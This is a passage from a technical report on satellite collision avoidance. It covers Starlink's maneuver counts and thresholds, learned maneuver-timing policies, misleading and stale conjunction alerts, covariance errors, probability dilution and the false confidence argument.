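Hejduk and colleagues judge the method adequate for debris, whose predicted paths are mostly stable, as long as the threshold is cautious. But they report that some burns cause a safety problem more than 12 hours later, beyond the period the software checks, and that the need for a further burn is then "simply accepted". This is reasonable for a satellite that checks its path every ten minutes and can move within hours, because it will probably detect the new conjunction in time, but not for one that needs two days to get out of the way.

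Since 2023, SpaceX has added its own data source. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a system that observes passing objects about 30 million times a day using nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras with which Starlink satellites work out their orientation. It returns screening results within minutes instead of hours. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August 2026. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink, said in a talk that the service covers about 90 percent of the maneuvering satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches*.

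Two close calls, both known from SpaceX's account, show how faster data can help the policy. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* reports that in one of them, on October 1, 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another satellite at about 9 kilometers. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite maneuvered, and the predicted miss distance shrank to 57 meters. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to restore a margin of 1 kilometer.

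In August 2026, the updated alert in a similar case came only 30 minutes ahead, too late for a burn. The Starlink satellite instead turned edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two objects passed 134 meters apart. A simple rule of burning or not burning would leave out this option. Pc grows with the square of the combined radius, so halving the radius that a satellite presents to the other object can cut Pc by up to a factor of four without using the main thrusters.

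Neither case shows whether SpaceX still uses the 2023 cycle. The 12-hour lock never applied to collision avoidance, so a reaction four hours ahead is consistent with either the old design or a new one. *Stargaze* gives no current figures for the ten-minute interval, the 48-hour look-ahead or the lock, and SpaceX may have changed any of them.

### What 207,152 maneuvers prevented

SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance maneuvers by Starlink satellites in the six months to the end of May, in a July 2026 filing to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses Starlink. First-generation satellites performed 65,137 of them, or about 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites performed 142,015, or about 46. The satellites "nominally" maneuver when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance,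 but the report doesn't give the distances.

The threshold has fallen. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* reports second-hand that it was 1 in 100,000 at first and later 1 in a million. The current value was already in use by late 2025, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*, which summarizes a *New Scientist* report on SpaceX's previous filing. Earlier maneuver counts come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Pultarova.

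| Six months ending | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The count quadrupled in a year and a half, while the constellation grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026. The stricter threshold probably explains part of the difference, and crowding explains some of it too. Sgobba points out that doubling the satellites in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. The totals don't separate these two effects, nor do they separate burns made in response to a new threat from follow-on burns that an earlier maneuver made necessary.

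It is tempting to read the total as a count of collisions avoided. Assume instead that every maneuver answered a calibrated Pc of exactly 3 in 10 million, and that each one removed the whole of that risk. Together they would have prevented

207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06 collisions

On that assumption, if no satellite had moved for six months, there would have been about a 6 percent chance of a collision.

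The true figure could be very different, because the satellites start to maneuver at a Pc of 3 in 10 million, and many conjunctions must have been well above that. If just one maneuver in a thousand responded to a Pc of 1 in 1,000, those 207 maneuvers would have prevented 0.2 collisions, three times the total in the first calculation. If all the maneuvers had responded to a Pc of 1 in 10,000, they would have prevented about 21. But some of the burns that the miss-distance criteria triggered may have responded to a Pc below 3 in 10 million. Estimating the benefit would require the distribution of Pc at the moment of decision, and the report gives only the threshold. The calculation also ignores any risk that the maneuvers created.

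Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, worries about the risk that remains after each maneuver. He told Pultarova that a maneuver brings Pc down to about 1 in a million, so a million maneuvers leave a total risk the operator can't eliminate. If the number of maneuvers keeps rising as expected, he says, Starlink will reach its millionth maneuver as early as June 2027.

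His figure of 1 in a million can't apply to every Starlink maneuver, because the satellites now move when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million, which is already lower. But his reasoning holds for any remaining risk above zero. Even if every maneuver left a risk of only 1 in 10 million, a constellation that performed a million maneuvers a year would average one collision a decade from conjunctions it had already maneuvered to avoid.

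### Learning when to wait

A threshold policy cannot weigh the fuel saved by burning early against the better information gained by waiting. Ferrara and colleagues tried to weigh the two explicitly in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*. A Markov decision process describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to the next, and a penalty for each outcome. As in the hidden Markov models that Catulo and colleagues used for forecasting, once the current state is known, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next.

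Each simulated conjunction lasts for up to 21 messages, about eight hours apart. At each message, the state has three parts: the predicted miss distance d, the uncertainty σ in the debris's position along its orbit, and whether the satellite has already maneuvered. The policy chooses to delay or maneuver at each message until the satellite maneuvers, after which it has no more decisions to make.

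While the policy delays, the data change at random from one message to the next:

d_next = d × (1 + w_d)  and  σ_next = σ × (1 + w_σ)

The researchers fitted the distributions of the random changes w_d and w_σ to the data from ESA's forecasting competition, separately for each time step. They treated the two changes as independent for simplicity. The policy's task is to minimize the expected value of

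cost = η × (propellant used) + (1 − η) × (risk at the end)

The risk term is 1 if the final Pc is above the threshold and −1 if it isn't. Training maximizes a reward equal to the negative of this cost. The weight η, which was 0.25 by default, sets the importance of propellant. At η = 1, risk would have no effect on the reward, and the best policy would be never to move.

In the model, a satellite maneuvers by burning into a slightly higher orbit, drifting, and then burning again to return. The propellant required for a given shift is roughly inversely proportional to the number of orbits spent drifting. Waiting to maneuver therefore increases the propellant needed, but it also allows time to collect new data, which may show that no burn is necessary.

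The policy was a small neural network that converted the state and the time into a probability of maneuvering. Training on many simulated conjunctions made the actions that led to low costs more likely. Ferrara and colleagues compared the policy with a cut-off rule, under which the operator waits until 24 hours before closest approach and then decides. The paper doesn't report the number of maneuvers, so the last column shows an estimate, which is the total propellant divided by the average per maneuver.

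| Events | Policy | Total propellant | Average per maneuver | Approximate maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trained | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | 320 |
| Synthetic | 24-hour cut-off | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | 230 |
| Historical | Trained | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | 230 |
| Historical | 24-hour cut-off | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | 130 |

On synthetic events, the trained policy halved the propellant per maneuver and used about a third less in total. On historical events, it still used less propellant per maneuver, but it maneuvered so much more often that it used more overall. The average per maneuver can make a policy look better than it is, because adding small, unnecessary burns lowers the average.

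The paper's detailed results are less favorable to the trained policy than its abstract, which claims equal if not higher guarantees against collision risk. In the default test on synthetic events, the cut-off rule's false-positive rate was 7.4 percent lower than the trained policy's, so it made fewer unnecessary maneuvers. When the researchers varied the weight on propellant, the trained policy did worse than the cut-off rule in both directions, maneuvering less often in high-risk conjunctions and more often in low-risk ones.

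The model also leaves out some drawbacks of moving early. It assumes that a satellite can stay away from its working orbit for long periods with no penalty for lost service, and that the new trajectory creates no new conjunctions. Including these effects would make a policy that maneuvers more often perform worse. The study therefore gives good reason to optimize the timing of maneuvers, but only weak support for using this particular policy.

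A policy's success rate can be even less informative. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, the source of the older Starlink thresholds, reports that a policy trained by trial and error in simulation avoided a collision in 97.5 percent of 1,000 encounters in geostationary orbit, compared with 20.7 percent for a rule-based controller. But the simulation gave the policy every object's exact position, and the policy used an average of 254 kilograms of propellant per encounter. A satellite that took no action collided in every run, so the test included no cases in which not maneuvering was the right decision, although it is the right decision in nearly all real conjunctions.

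### When the policy changes what happens next

ESA's competition tested forecasters by replaying old messages, which is fair because a forecast doesn't affect the next message. But once a policy fires the thrusters, the recorded messages no longer apply, and the test has to use a model or an assumption for what happens next. Ferrara and colleagues assume that the burn works and that no new object comes close to the satellite.

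A real burn changes which objects the satellite will meet, as the follow-on maneuvers in Starlink's cycle show. Without an updated ephemeris, the catalog's orbit for the satellite is also wrong until sensors have observed the new one. If the thruster pushed slightly more or less than planned, even the operator's own prediction will drift away from the true orbit. The next message may also reflect another operator's reaction to the move. A good score on undisturbed conjunctions therefore doesn't show how well a forecaster will do on one that arises hours after a burn, with few messages and a poorly known orbit.

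Old conjunction records are a better guide to what a new policy would face when the satellite seldom maneuvers. ESA's satellites maneuvered a little more than once a year, so their records are a fair guide. The average Starlink satellite now performs an avoidance maneuver about every nine days, and warnings can start seven days before closest approach. If the maneuvers were spread at random, more than half of all seven-day periods would contain at least one. Hejduk and colleagues add that burns to keep a satellite in its slot are often daily. The conjunctions on record for a satellite that moves this often depend partly on the policy it was using, and a different threshold would have produced different ones.

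Avoidance burns are tiny, and most predicted encounters will stay harmless after one. A shift of a few hundred meters makes no practical difference to a conjunction in which the objects were going to miss by 20 kilometers. A satellite that rarely moves can therefore manage with a careful screening before each burn. But because collisions are rare, a test can be accurate for typical conjunctions and still be wrong about the risk. In the example of the ten conjunctions, nine of the unscreened burns were harmless, and the tenth accounted for 99 percent of the risk remaining under the policy.

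A closed-loop test deals with this by letting the policy's actions change what happens next. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) tests policies for several spacecraft this way. The software first computes each policy on a simplified grid of possible states, because the full problem would be too hard to solve, then runs it in a simulator where the spacecraft move continuously. At each stage the policy selects a burn, the simulator applies it, and the next decision starts from the resulting orbit. The study repeats this 200 times for each conjunction, with random variation, and compares the policies with rules of thumb like those operators use.

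The simulator doesn't use the grid, so a policy that looks good only because of the grid's simplifications will perform badly in it. But a closed-loop test includes only the objects and errors its designers put into it. If the simulation covers a single conjunction and ends at closest approach, a burn that leads to a collision with another object two days later will still get a perfect score.

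## Misleading alerts: when the warning itself is wrong

A misleading alert is one whose stated risk or geometry is materially wrong because its inputs are wrong. It can be a false alarm, which overstates the risk, or a false all-clear, which understates it. A safe pass doesn't by itself show that a warning was misleading. If the inputs are sound, 999 out of 1,000 warnings with a collision probability (Pc) of 1 in 1,000 should end with the two objects passing each other safely.

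The outcome rarely shows whether an alert was misleading, because the objects nearly always miss each other. An investigator has to use later tracking to work out where the objects were and compare that with the prediction, which a system that must decide before closest approach can't do.

### How a warning goes wrong

The earlier example of the research satellite and the rocket fragment shows how much each kind of error matters. With a predicted miss of 500 meters along the long axis of the uncertainty ellipse and 100 meters along the short axis, the correct Pc is 3.7 in 10,000.

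An ephemeris is biased if its errors are consistently in one direction. If a bias of 200 meters makes the miss along the short axis look like 300 meters instead of 100, Pc drops to 7 in a million and the operator does not move the satellite. If the same bias instead increases the apparent miss along the long axis, Pc is still 2.3 in 10,000, and the operator would probably move the satellite.

The effect of a wrong covariance is less intuitive. In this example, Pc falls whether the stated uncertainties are too small or too large:

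| Stated standard deviations | Pc |
|---|---|
| One third of the correct values | 1.1 in a million |
| Half | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| Correct | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| Double | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Ten times | 0.1 in 10,000 |

Pc can come out too low when the uncertainties are too small, because the calculation then treats the predicted miss as nearly certain. It can also come out too low when they are too large, because the fragment's possible positions are spread so widely that few of them coincide with the satellite. Operators therefore can't make a covariance safe by enlarging it. *Covariance Realism Is Not Enough* objects that attempts to make covariances more realistic have usually just made them larger. When the predicted miss is close to zero, a covariance that is too small causes a false alarm instead, since halving both standard deviations roughly quadruples Pc. Mashiku and colleagues warn that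 inaccurate covariances can lead operators to put harmless events ahead of real risks.

An error in an object's size distorts the collision probability (Pc), which grows with the square of the two objects' combined radius. The US Commerce Department is building a civilian replacement for the military warning service, called the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026), the system assumes a radius of 5 meters for a satellite, 3 meters for a rocket body and 1 meter for debris if an operator hasn't supplied the object's size. If a satellite's radius were 50 centimeters and a fragment's were 10 centimeters, these defaults would make Pc 100 times too high. The handbook warns of such overestimates, but Pc would be too low if a satellite were larger than the default.

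A warning can also concern the wrong object. *Determination of Orbit Cross Tag Events and Maneuvers with Orbit Detective* defines cross-tagging as assigning observations to the wrong satellite, which can spoil the orbit estimates of both satellites involved. This is a particular problem after launches that release dozens of satellites close together. In *Supplemental General Perturbations (SupGP) Element Sets for Modern Space Operations*, Kuciapinski and Kelso (2023) report that such errors occur regularly, and that radar and optical tracking takes at least 8 to 10 days after a Starlink launch to identify every satellite. Both work at CelesTrak, which publishes alternative orbit data derived from operators' own measurements.

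After a launch in June 2025, a contributor to a forum thread called *Transporter-14 Rideshare* compared the radio signal of a small satellite, TPA-1, with the predicted paths of two cataloged objects. The signal didn't fit the object listed as TPA-1 but closely fitted the other. A mistake like this could lead a collision avoidance system to use the wrong size for an object, or to treat a satellite that can maneuver as one that can't. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) also points out that nobody can warn a satellite's owner without knowing which satellite it is.

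Repeated messages can make a prediction seem more certain than it is if the policy counts them as separate evidence. Two messages based on the same orbit estimate contain the same error, so the second doesn't confirm the first. Kuciapinski and Kelso mention occasional outages, corruption and duplication in the public orbit data.

Someone could also deliberately publish false data to make other satellites move or to hide where a satellite is going. Such data may obey the laws of motion, so a check for impossible orbits won't catch them. A digital signature can establish who sent the data, but not whether they are true.

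### SpaceX's complaints and the outside evidence

In its July 2026 filing, SpaceX lists several faults in the ephemerides it receives from other operators. Some show satellites in stable circular orbits as being on suborbital or highly eccentric paths. Others diverge significantly from the actual path or have notable biases, and some come with covariances too small to cover the real errors. SpaceX says unreliable thrusters and poorly planned maneuvers often contribute to the inaccuracies. Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, a trade-press article on the company's previous filing, reported much the same complaints half a year earlier.

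This is one operator's account of others, and SpaceX doesn't say how many ephemerides had each fault. It also has an interest in the argument, because in the same filing it asks the regulator to impose SpaceX's own reporting duties on every operator. But SpaceX receives more of these data than almost anyone, and the faults it describes are specific enough to check.

*Limitations of Current Practices in Uncooperative Space Surveillance* compared two sets of public orbit summaries for some Starlink satellites, one derived from the operator's data and one from outside tracking. The operator-based set was 52 percent more accurate on average. The comparison covers only one operator, and the summaries are cruder than the ephemerides used for collision avoidance. Still, the result is a good reason not to discard all operator data just because some operators publish bad files.

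CelesTrak runs a similar comparison continuously. In April 2026, its *Supplemental GP Data* listed 954 Starlink objects for which it found no match between SpaceX's data and the Space Force's public orbits. These may not all be identification errors, since Kuciapinski and Kelso show many failed matches in July 2023, in the middle of a four-day outage of the public data.

There is less evidence about covariances. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites by radar, compared pairs of its own predictions for the same object and measured each difference in units of the stated uncertainty (the Mahalanobis distance). It found that 95.2 percent of the distances were 4 or less and 97.4 percent were below 5, and concluded that its covariances were realistic.

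The usual Pc formula assumes Gaussian errors. With such errors and correct covariances, at most about 1.4 percent of the distances should exceed 4, and about 0.03 percent should exceed 5. LeoLabs found 4.8 and 2.6 percent. Although the covariances suited the great majority of predictions, errors large enough to put the distance above 5 were dozens of times more common than the formula allows for. Such errors are the most likely cause of a false all-clear.

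How accurate the data must be depends on the threshold. In *Results of Comprehensive STCM Data Fusion Experiment*, Oltrogge, Wauthier and colleagues started from the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 and calculated the accuracy it requires. They reasoned that a threshold is useful only if the data are good enough for a dangerous conjunction to reach a Pc well above it. They set that level at five times the threshold, a factor they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For two objects with a combined radius of 1 meter, the standard deviation of each position can then be no more than 24 meters. For a combined radius of 10 meters, as in the rocket-fragment example, it can be as large as 235 meters.

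### When two sources disagree

In April 2021, the European Union's tracking service predicted a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a spent rocket body. Other analyses of the same pair put the chance at one in fifty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Neither object could maneuver, so nobody had to choose between the estimates, both of which were far above the usual threshold.

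In early 2024 the US government ran an experiment that shows how often the choice would matter. Two companies tracked objects in low orbit and a third calculated the orbits, so that the government could compare the results with the Defense Department's (Hejduk, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *The TraCSS Consolidated pathfinder*). For more than 4,000 conjunctions, both systems used the same ephemeris for the satellite, so any difference came from their estimates of the other object.

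The researchers rated each event by its Pc between 12 and 24 hours before closest approach. Red meant above 1 in 10,000, which usually calls for a maneuver. Green meant below 1 in 10 million, which operators normally ignore, and yellow covered everything between. At least one system rated 584 events red:

| Ratings by the two systems | Events |
|---|---|
| Both red | 377 |
| One red, one yellow | 138 |
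| One red, one green | 69 |

In about 12 percent of these events, one system would have advised a maneuver while the other dismissed the conjunction. The rate could differ in ordinary operations because the researchers chose a broad mix of conjunctions and few of the objects were poorly tracked.

The Defense Department's covariances were more dependable than the commercial ones because the correction they needed varied much less from case to case, though the typical correction was often about the same. But when Hejduk and colleagues examined two of the disagreements in detail, the systems' past accuracy on the object in question favored the Defense Department's estimate in one case and the commercial estimate in the other. They conclude that there is no regularly reliable method for choosing between such results.

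A policy that receives both estimates needs a rule for combining them. If it moves the satellite whenever either source is red, it responds to 584 of these events. If it requires both to be red, it responds to 377 and ignores 207 warnings, some of which may be correct. Averaging the estimates also requires a choice, because the type of average can change the decision. For estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million, the ordinary average is 5 in 10,000, which is above the threshold for a burn, while averaging the logarithms gives about 3 in a million, which is below it.

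More tracking may not reduce the uncertainty. When the commercial tracking companies gave priority to objects in the Defense Department's conjunctions, they typically collected 1.5 to 2 times as many tracks a day, but the uncertainties hardly changed. Most of the objects were already well tracked, and the rest were probably too small or difficult for the commercial sensors to track.

Two sources that agree may be repeating the same mistake. TraCSS uses the same family of software as the military system it is meant to replace, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The commercial companies in the experiment used their own sensors but relied on the public military catalog to decide where to point them. A second source is most useful when its sensors, software and model of the atmosphere all differ from those of the first.

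Combining sources can make a bad estimate look better than it is. Suppose two estimates of the fragment's position are a kilometer apart, each with a standard deviation of 100 meters. The standard formula for combining them puts the fragment halfway between, with a smaller standard deviation of about 70 meters. If either estimate was right, the combined position is 500 meters off. A system should therefore check that its sources are consistent before it combines them.

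### What an analyst and a policy do with a false alert

An analyst who receives a suspicious warning can check the tracking data behind it, compare it with earlier messages, and call the other operator. The analyst may also know that a certain operator's files are often wrong. If the recommendation still looks doubtful, the satellite stays on its current orbit until someone decides whether to move it.

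This check works only if the analyst makes it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough scrutiny, or to overlook a danger because the computer raised no alarm. An analyst who has approved several hundred sound recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Before an operator counts human approval as a safeguard, it should measure how many false alerts its analysts catch. It could mix false alerts into a realistic day's work, give half the analysts a recommended burn and the other half only the data, and compare how many each group catches.

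People can also review only a limited number of maneuvers. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in six months, or more than 1,100 a day. If an analyst spent an hour on each, SpaceX would need about 140 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to approve them.

A system that maneuvers on its own follows its rules even when its data are wrong. A false alarm may cause it to waste propellant or move into the path of a third object. Wrong data can also make it steer toward the object it is meant to avoid. If it receives a false all-clear, it will not respond to a real threat.

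Suppose the message places our rocket fragment 100 meters below the satellite's path, measured along the short axis, but the fragment will actually pass 300 meters above it. With the correct position, Pc is about 7 in a million and no burn is needed. The policy instead calculates a Pc of 3.7 in 10,000 and moves the satellite 300 meters upward. It then calculates a Pc of 2 in 10 million and records a success. In reality, the satellite is now level with the fragment and Pc is about 6 in 10,000, about 90 times higher than if the satellite had not moved. Screening the burn against the catalog wouldn't help if the catalog contained the same error.

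Automation can also repeat a mistake many times. SpaceX reported in its filing that Starlink satellites maneuvered 1,809 times in six months, or about ten times a day, to avoid one Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji. SpaceX doesn't say that this satellite's data were bad. But if a satellite like that had a biased ephemeris, the fleet could make the same error ten times a day until somebody noticed, even if each Starlink satellite responded correctly to the data it had.

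### Why a policy can't reject every odd message

Software can be set to reject any message that looks wrong, which works well when the data is physically impossible. For example, a satellite in a stable circular orbit can't follow a path that runs into the ground, and software can detect that error without knowing anything about the conjunction.

A message that is merely surprising is harder to judge, because real conjunctions can change abruptly. Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite whose conjunction appeared on the second day of monitoring and seemed to resolve by the third. It returned after a solar storm on the fifth day, leaving only a day to plan a maneuver. In another case, a storm produced a high-risk conjunction with only a few hours' notice. A filter that rejected sudden changes would have discarded both warnings. It would also have discarded a correct update in October 2025,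 which cut a Starlink satellite's predicted miss distance from 9 kilometers to 57 meters because the other satellite had maneuvered.

A statistical filter has the same problem in a milder form. If it compares each new position with the previous prediction and rejects the 5 percent of differences least likely under the stated uncertainties, it will reject one good message in twenty, even with perfect covariances. A looser limit rejects fewer good messages but lets larger errors through. Neither limit will catch a constant bias, because a fragment that is always 200 meters from its reported position can look consistent from one message to the next.

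An object's history offers a better check. Hejduk and colleagues, like Stroe and colleagues, calculate how far a covariance must be scaled to fit past errors, but they measure those errors against orbits reconstructed later from tracking instead of against the newest message. They repeat the calculation on many random samples to limit the effect of a few extreme values. If an operator's covariances have regularly been too small, a policy can call for enlarging them before calculating Pc. But reconstructed orbits have errors too. Even after the researchers excluded suspect ones, the military and commercial reconstructions differed by more than 100 meters in about a quarter of comparisons.

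When the policy rejects a message, it should still account for the object. If another operator's ephemeris is plainly impossible, the policy should go back to the orbit derived from tracking, with a wider uncertainty because that orbit may omit a planned burn. If the remaining data can't support a decision, the policy has to hand the decision to an operator while there is still time to act.

### Tests with false data

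To test all this, engineers need a simulator that keeps two sets of data. One contains the correct orbits, sizes and uncertainties, which the policy never receives. The other contains the messages it receives, with deliberate errors added. After the policy acts, the simulator uses the correct data to calculate the remaining risk, called the true Pc below.

The following tests use the rocket-fragment example where possible. An operator would replace the numbers with ones that suit its satellite.

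| Error injected | Size and timing | Information available to the policy | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the fragment's reported position is 200 m too close along the short axis | Raises Pc from 7 in a million to 3.7 in 10,000 in one message, 24 hours ahead | Earlier messages with the larger miss | Wait for the next message if a later burn is possible; otherwise make a screened burn | A burn when waiting was possible, or a higher true Pc than before |
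| False all-clear: the standard deviations are a third of the correct values | Lowers Pc from 3.7 in 10,000 to 1.1 in a million in every message from three days ahead | Successive predictions that differ by more than the stated uncertainties allow | Correct the uncertainties and burn, or hand over in time | True Pc still above 1 in 10,000 at closest approach |
| Two sources disagree about the fragment's orbit | Pc of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 100 million, 18 hours ahead; each source is right in half the runs | Both messages and each source's record on that object | A burn that is safe under both orbits, or a handover in time | True Pc above 1 in 10,000, or no decision by the commitment point |
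| One orbit estimate arrives twice under different source names | Same 200 m error in both copies, 18 hours ahead | Identical positions and uncertainties | Count the estimate once | The second copy changes the decision |
| Another operator's ephemeris runs into the ground | Replaces a correct file 12 hours ahead | The impossible path and an orbit from tracking | Discard the file and use the tracking orbit | The other satellite disappears from the screening |

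The engineers have to measure failure by the true probability of collision (Pc), because counting simulated collisions would miss most of the failures. They should also record how much propellant the policy uses and how often it hands a conjunction to a person, since a policy could pass several of these tests by handing over every conjunction.

Each type of error should be tested at many sizes. A 50-kilometer bias is easy to catch, and a 5-meter bias hardly affects Pc, so the most dangerous errors are probably those just too small for the filter to detect. The timing of errors should also vary, because an error that a policy can safely wait out three days ahead may force a decision if it arrives an hour before the commitment point.

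The tests should also include surprising messages that are true, such as a conjunction that vanishes and returns after a solar storm. Without them, the policy that rejects the most messages will get the best score on false alarms. An operator with a large constellation should also send the same false ephemeris to many simulated satellites at once and count the burns they make before any part of the system detects that the warnings have a common source.

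## Stale estimates: when old data make a conjunction look safe

An estimate is stale when it no longer describes the object because time has passed, conditions have changed or the object has maneuvered. A stale estimate may have been correct when the sensors and software produced it, unlike a misleading alert.

### How an estimate ages

In low orbit, drag is the main cause of error in old position estimates. Air resistance lowers an orbit, and a lower orbit takes less time to complete, so an object that loses more height than predicted reaches the crossing point early. Each meter of height error adds about 9.4 meters of error along the track every orbit. The height error also grows from day to day, so the error along the track grows with the square of the elapsed time.

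Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, report that one Russian Earth observation satellite was sinking by about 38 meters a day in early May 2024. If a forecaster had misjudged that rate by 5 percent, then at 15 orbits a day the predicted position would have been wrong by roughly 130 meters after one day, 540 meters after two and 1,200 meters after three.

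The covariance allows for errors like these because it grows with the length of the prediction. It keeps growing until an update arrives, so a policy can use it to detect when the position has become uncertain.

Other changes leave the covariance as it was. If a satellite makes an unannounced maneuver, the old covariance describes the uncertainty around a path the satellite has left. An unforecast solar storm has a similar effect, and so does a frozen data feed that keeps delivering an old message. In these cases, the policy is using a small covariance around the wrong position.

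### Why worse data can lower Pc

The collision probability (Pc) can fall as data age even when the covariance is correct. If the uncertainty is the same in both directions of the conjunction plane, the short formula for Pc becomes

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius, d the predicted miss distance and σ the standard deviation. The formula holds when R is small compared with σ. For a combined radius of 10 meters and a predicted miss of 500 meters, it gives the following values:

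| σ | Pc | Response at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.0002 in 10,000 | Stay |
| 250 m | 1.1 in 10,000 | Maneuver |
| 354 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | Maneuver |
| 500 m | 1.2 in 10,000 | Maneuver |
| 1,000 m | 0.44 in 10,000 | Stay |
| 2,000 m | 0.12 in 10,000 | Stay |

With fresh tracking and a σ of 250 meters, the operator moves the satellite. If updates fail to arrive and σ grows to 1,000 meters, the operator leaves it where it is, even though the predicted miss distance is the same and the operator knows less.

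Specialists call this probability dilution. A larger σ makes an error as large as 500 meters more likely, which raises Pc. As with the oversized covariances behind some misleading alerts, it also spreads the probability more thinly, which lowers Pc. The two effects balance where the derivative of the logarithm of Pc with respect to σ² is zero:

−1/σ² + d²/(2σ⁴) = 0, so σ = d/√2

For a 500-meter miss, the probability of collision (Pc) peaks when the position uncertainty is 354 meters. Above that, in what specialists call the dilution region, more uncertainty lowers Pc.

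Lowering the threshold moves the problem without removing it. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would trigger a maneuver at a σ of 1,000 meters, but not once σ passed about 2,200 meters. Even a predicted miss of zero can't raise Pc above R²/2σ², so a threshold T can never trigger when

σ > R / √(2T)

For a combined radius of 10 meters, this limit is about 700 meters at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, 2.2 kilometers at 1 in 100,000, and 13 kilometers at Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million. Lowering the threshold tenfold extends the limit only about threefold, and it also adds maneuvers for conjunctions that the operator understands well.

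### The false confidence argument

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution is a symptom of a more serious problem. They assume that two objects are going to collide and calculate how often the tracking data would reveal it.

In a head-on collision the true miss is zero, but tracking errors scatter the predicted positions. The chance that errors alone produce a predicted miss greater than d is exp(−d²/2σ²), the same exponential as in the formula for Pc. It follows that a threshold T misses this share of head-on collisions:

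share missed = 2Tσ² / R², up to a maximum of 1

With a combined radius of 10 meters and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the policy misses 2 percent of head-on collisions at a σ of 100 meters, 12.5 percent at 250 meters and half at 500 meters. Beyond about 700 meters it misses all of them. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit with a σ of 100 meters and also found that 2 percent fell below the threshold. At this σ, an operator who took "1 in 10,000" to be the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would understate that chance by a factor of 200.

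Balch and his co-authors used a higher threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, the level NASA then treated as high risk. If the uncertainty σ is ten times the combined radius, that threshold detects 91.2 percent of head-on collisions. At twenty times it detects 64.8 percent, and above 33.74 times it detects none. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 meters, an uncertainty of only 170 meters exceeds that limit.

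They trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. When the data are poor, an analyst should hesitate to believe either. But if Pc is 1 in 20,000, the rule requires the analyst to assign a probability of 19,999 in 20,000 to "no collision", however little evidence there is for it.

Recalculating an orbit from worse data does not move the satellite, so it does not make a collision less likely. More randomness in the orbit itself could. If two satellites were on a collision course and one had a faulty thruster that pushed it in a random direction, a stronger thruster really would reduce the chance of a collision.

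Balch and colleagues' theorem extends the argument to almost any probability distribution that represents incomplete knowledge of a fixed quantity. For any level of belief, some false statement will almost certainly receive at least that much. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that it receives little probability. The false statement that the value lies outside the region therefore receives nearly all of it. The theorem doesn't show that these false statements matter in practice, which Balch and colleagues say must be checked case by case. They do matter in a conjunction, because the small region is the disc where the objects collide.

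### In defense of Pc

NASA's conjunction analysts accept the mathematics and still use Pc. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the problem to two cars in a large parking lot. Someone who knows only that both cars are in the lot can reasonably doubt that they are side by side, but that doubt comes from the size of the lot, not from any information about the cars. The analysts therefore label a low Pc in the dilution region "no conclusion" instead of "safe".

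Hejduk and Snow argue that a satellite shouldn't maneuver when the data are too poor to support a conclusion about the risk. A burn can go wrong and it interrupts the mission, so they think it needs positive evidence. They also compare the risk with that from untracked debris. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) used a simulated catalog in which about 92 percent of the low-orbit objects big enough to disable a satellite were too small to track. Because operators accept that risk every day, Hejduk and Snow think it would be inconsistent to demand large burns whenever the data on a tracked object are poor. They add that when the data are bad enough, nobody can show that a burn would make the satellite safer.

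Probability theory also supports using Pc. If, before any tracking, the fragment was equally likely to cross the conjunction plane at any point, then Pc is the correct probability of collision given the data. Carpenter and his co-authors, who prefer another method, found that restricting this assumption to the screening volume usually changes the result very little. But Morris, Hejduk and Newman concede in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up Pc over many conjunctions may not give the true long-term frequency of collisions, because the derivation of Pc contains a questionable hidden assumption.

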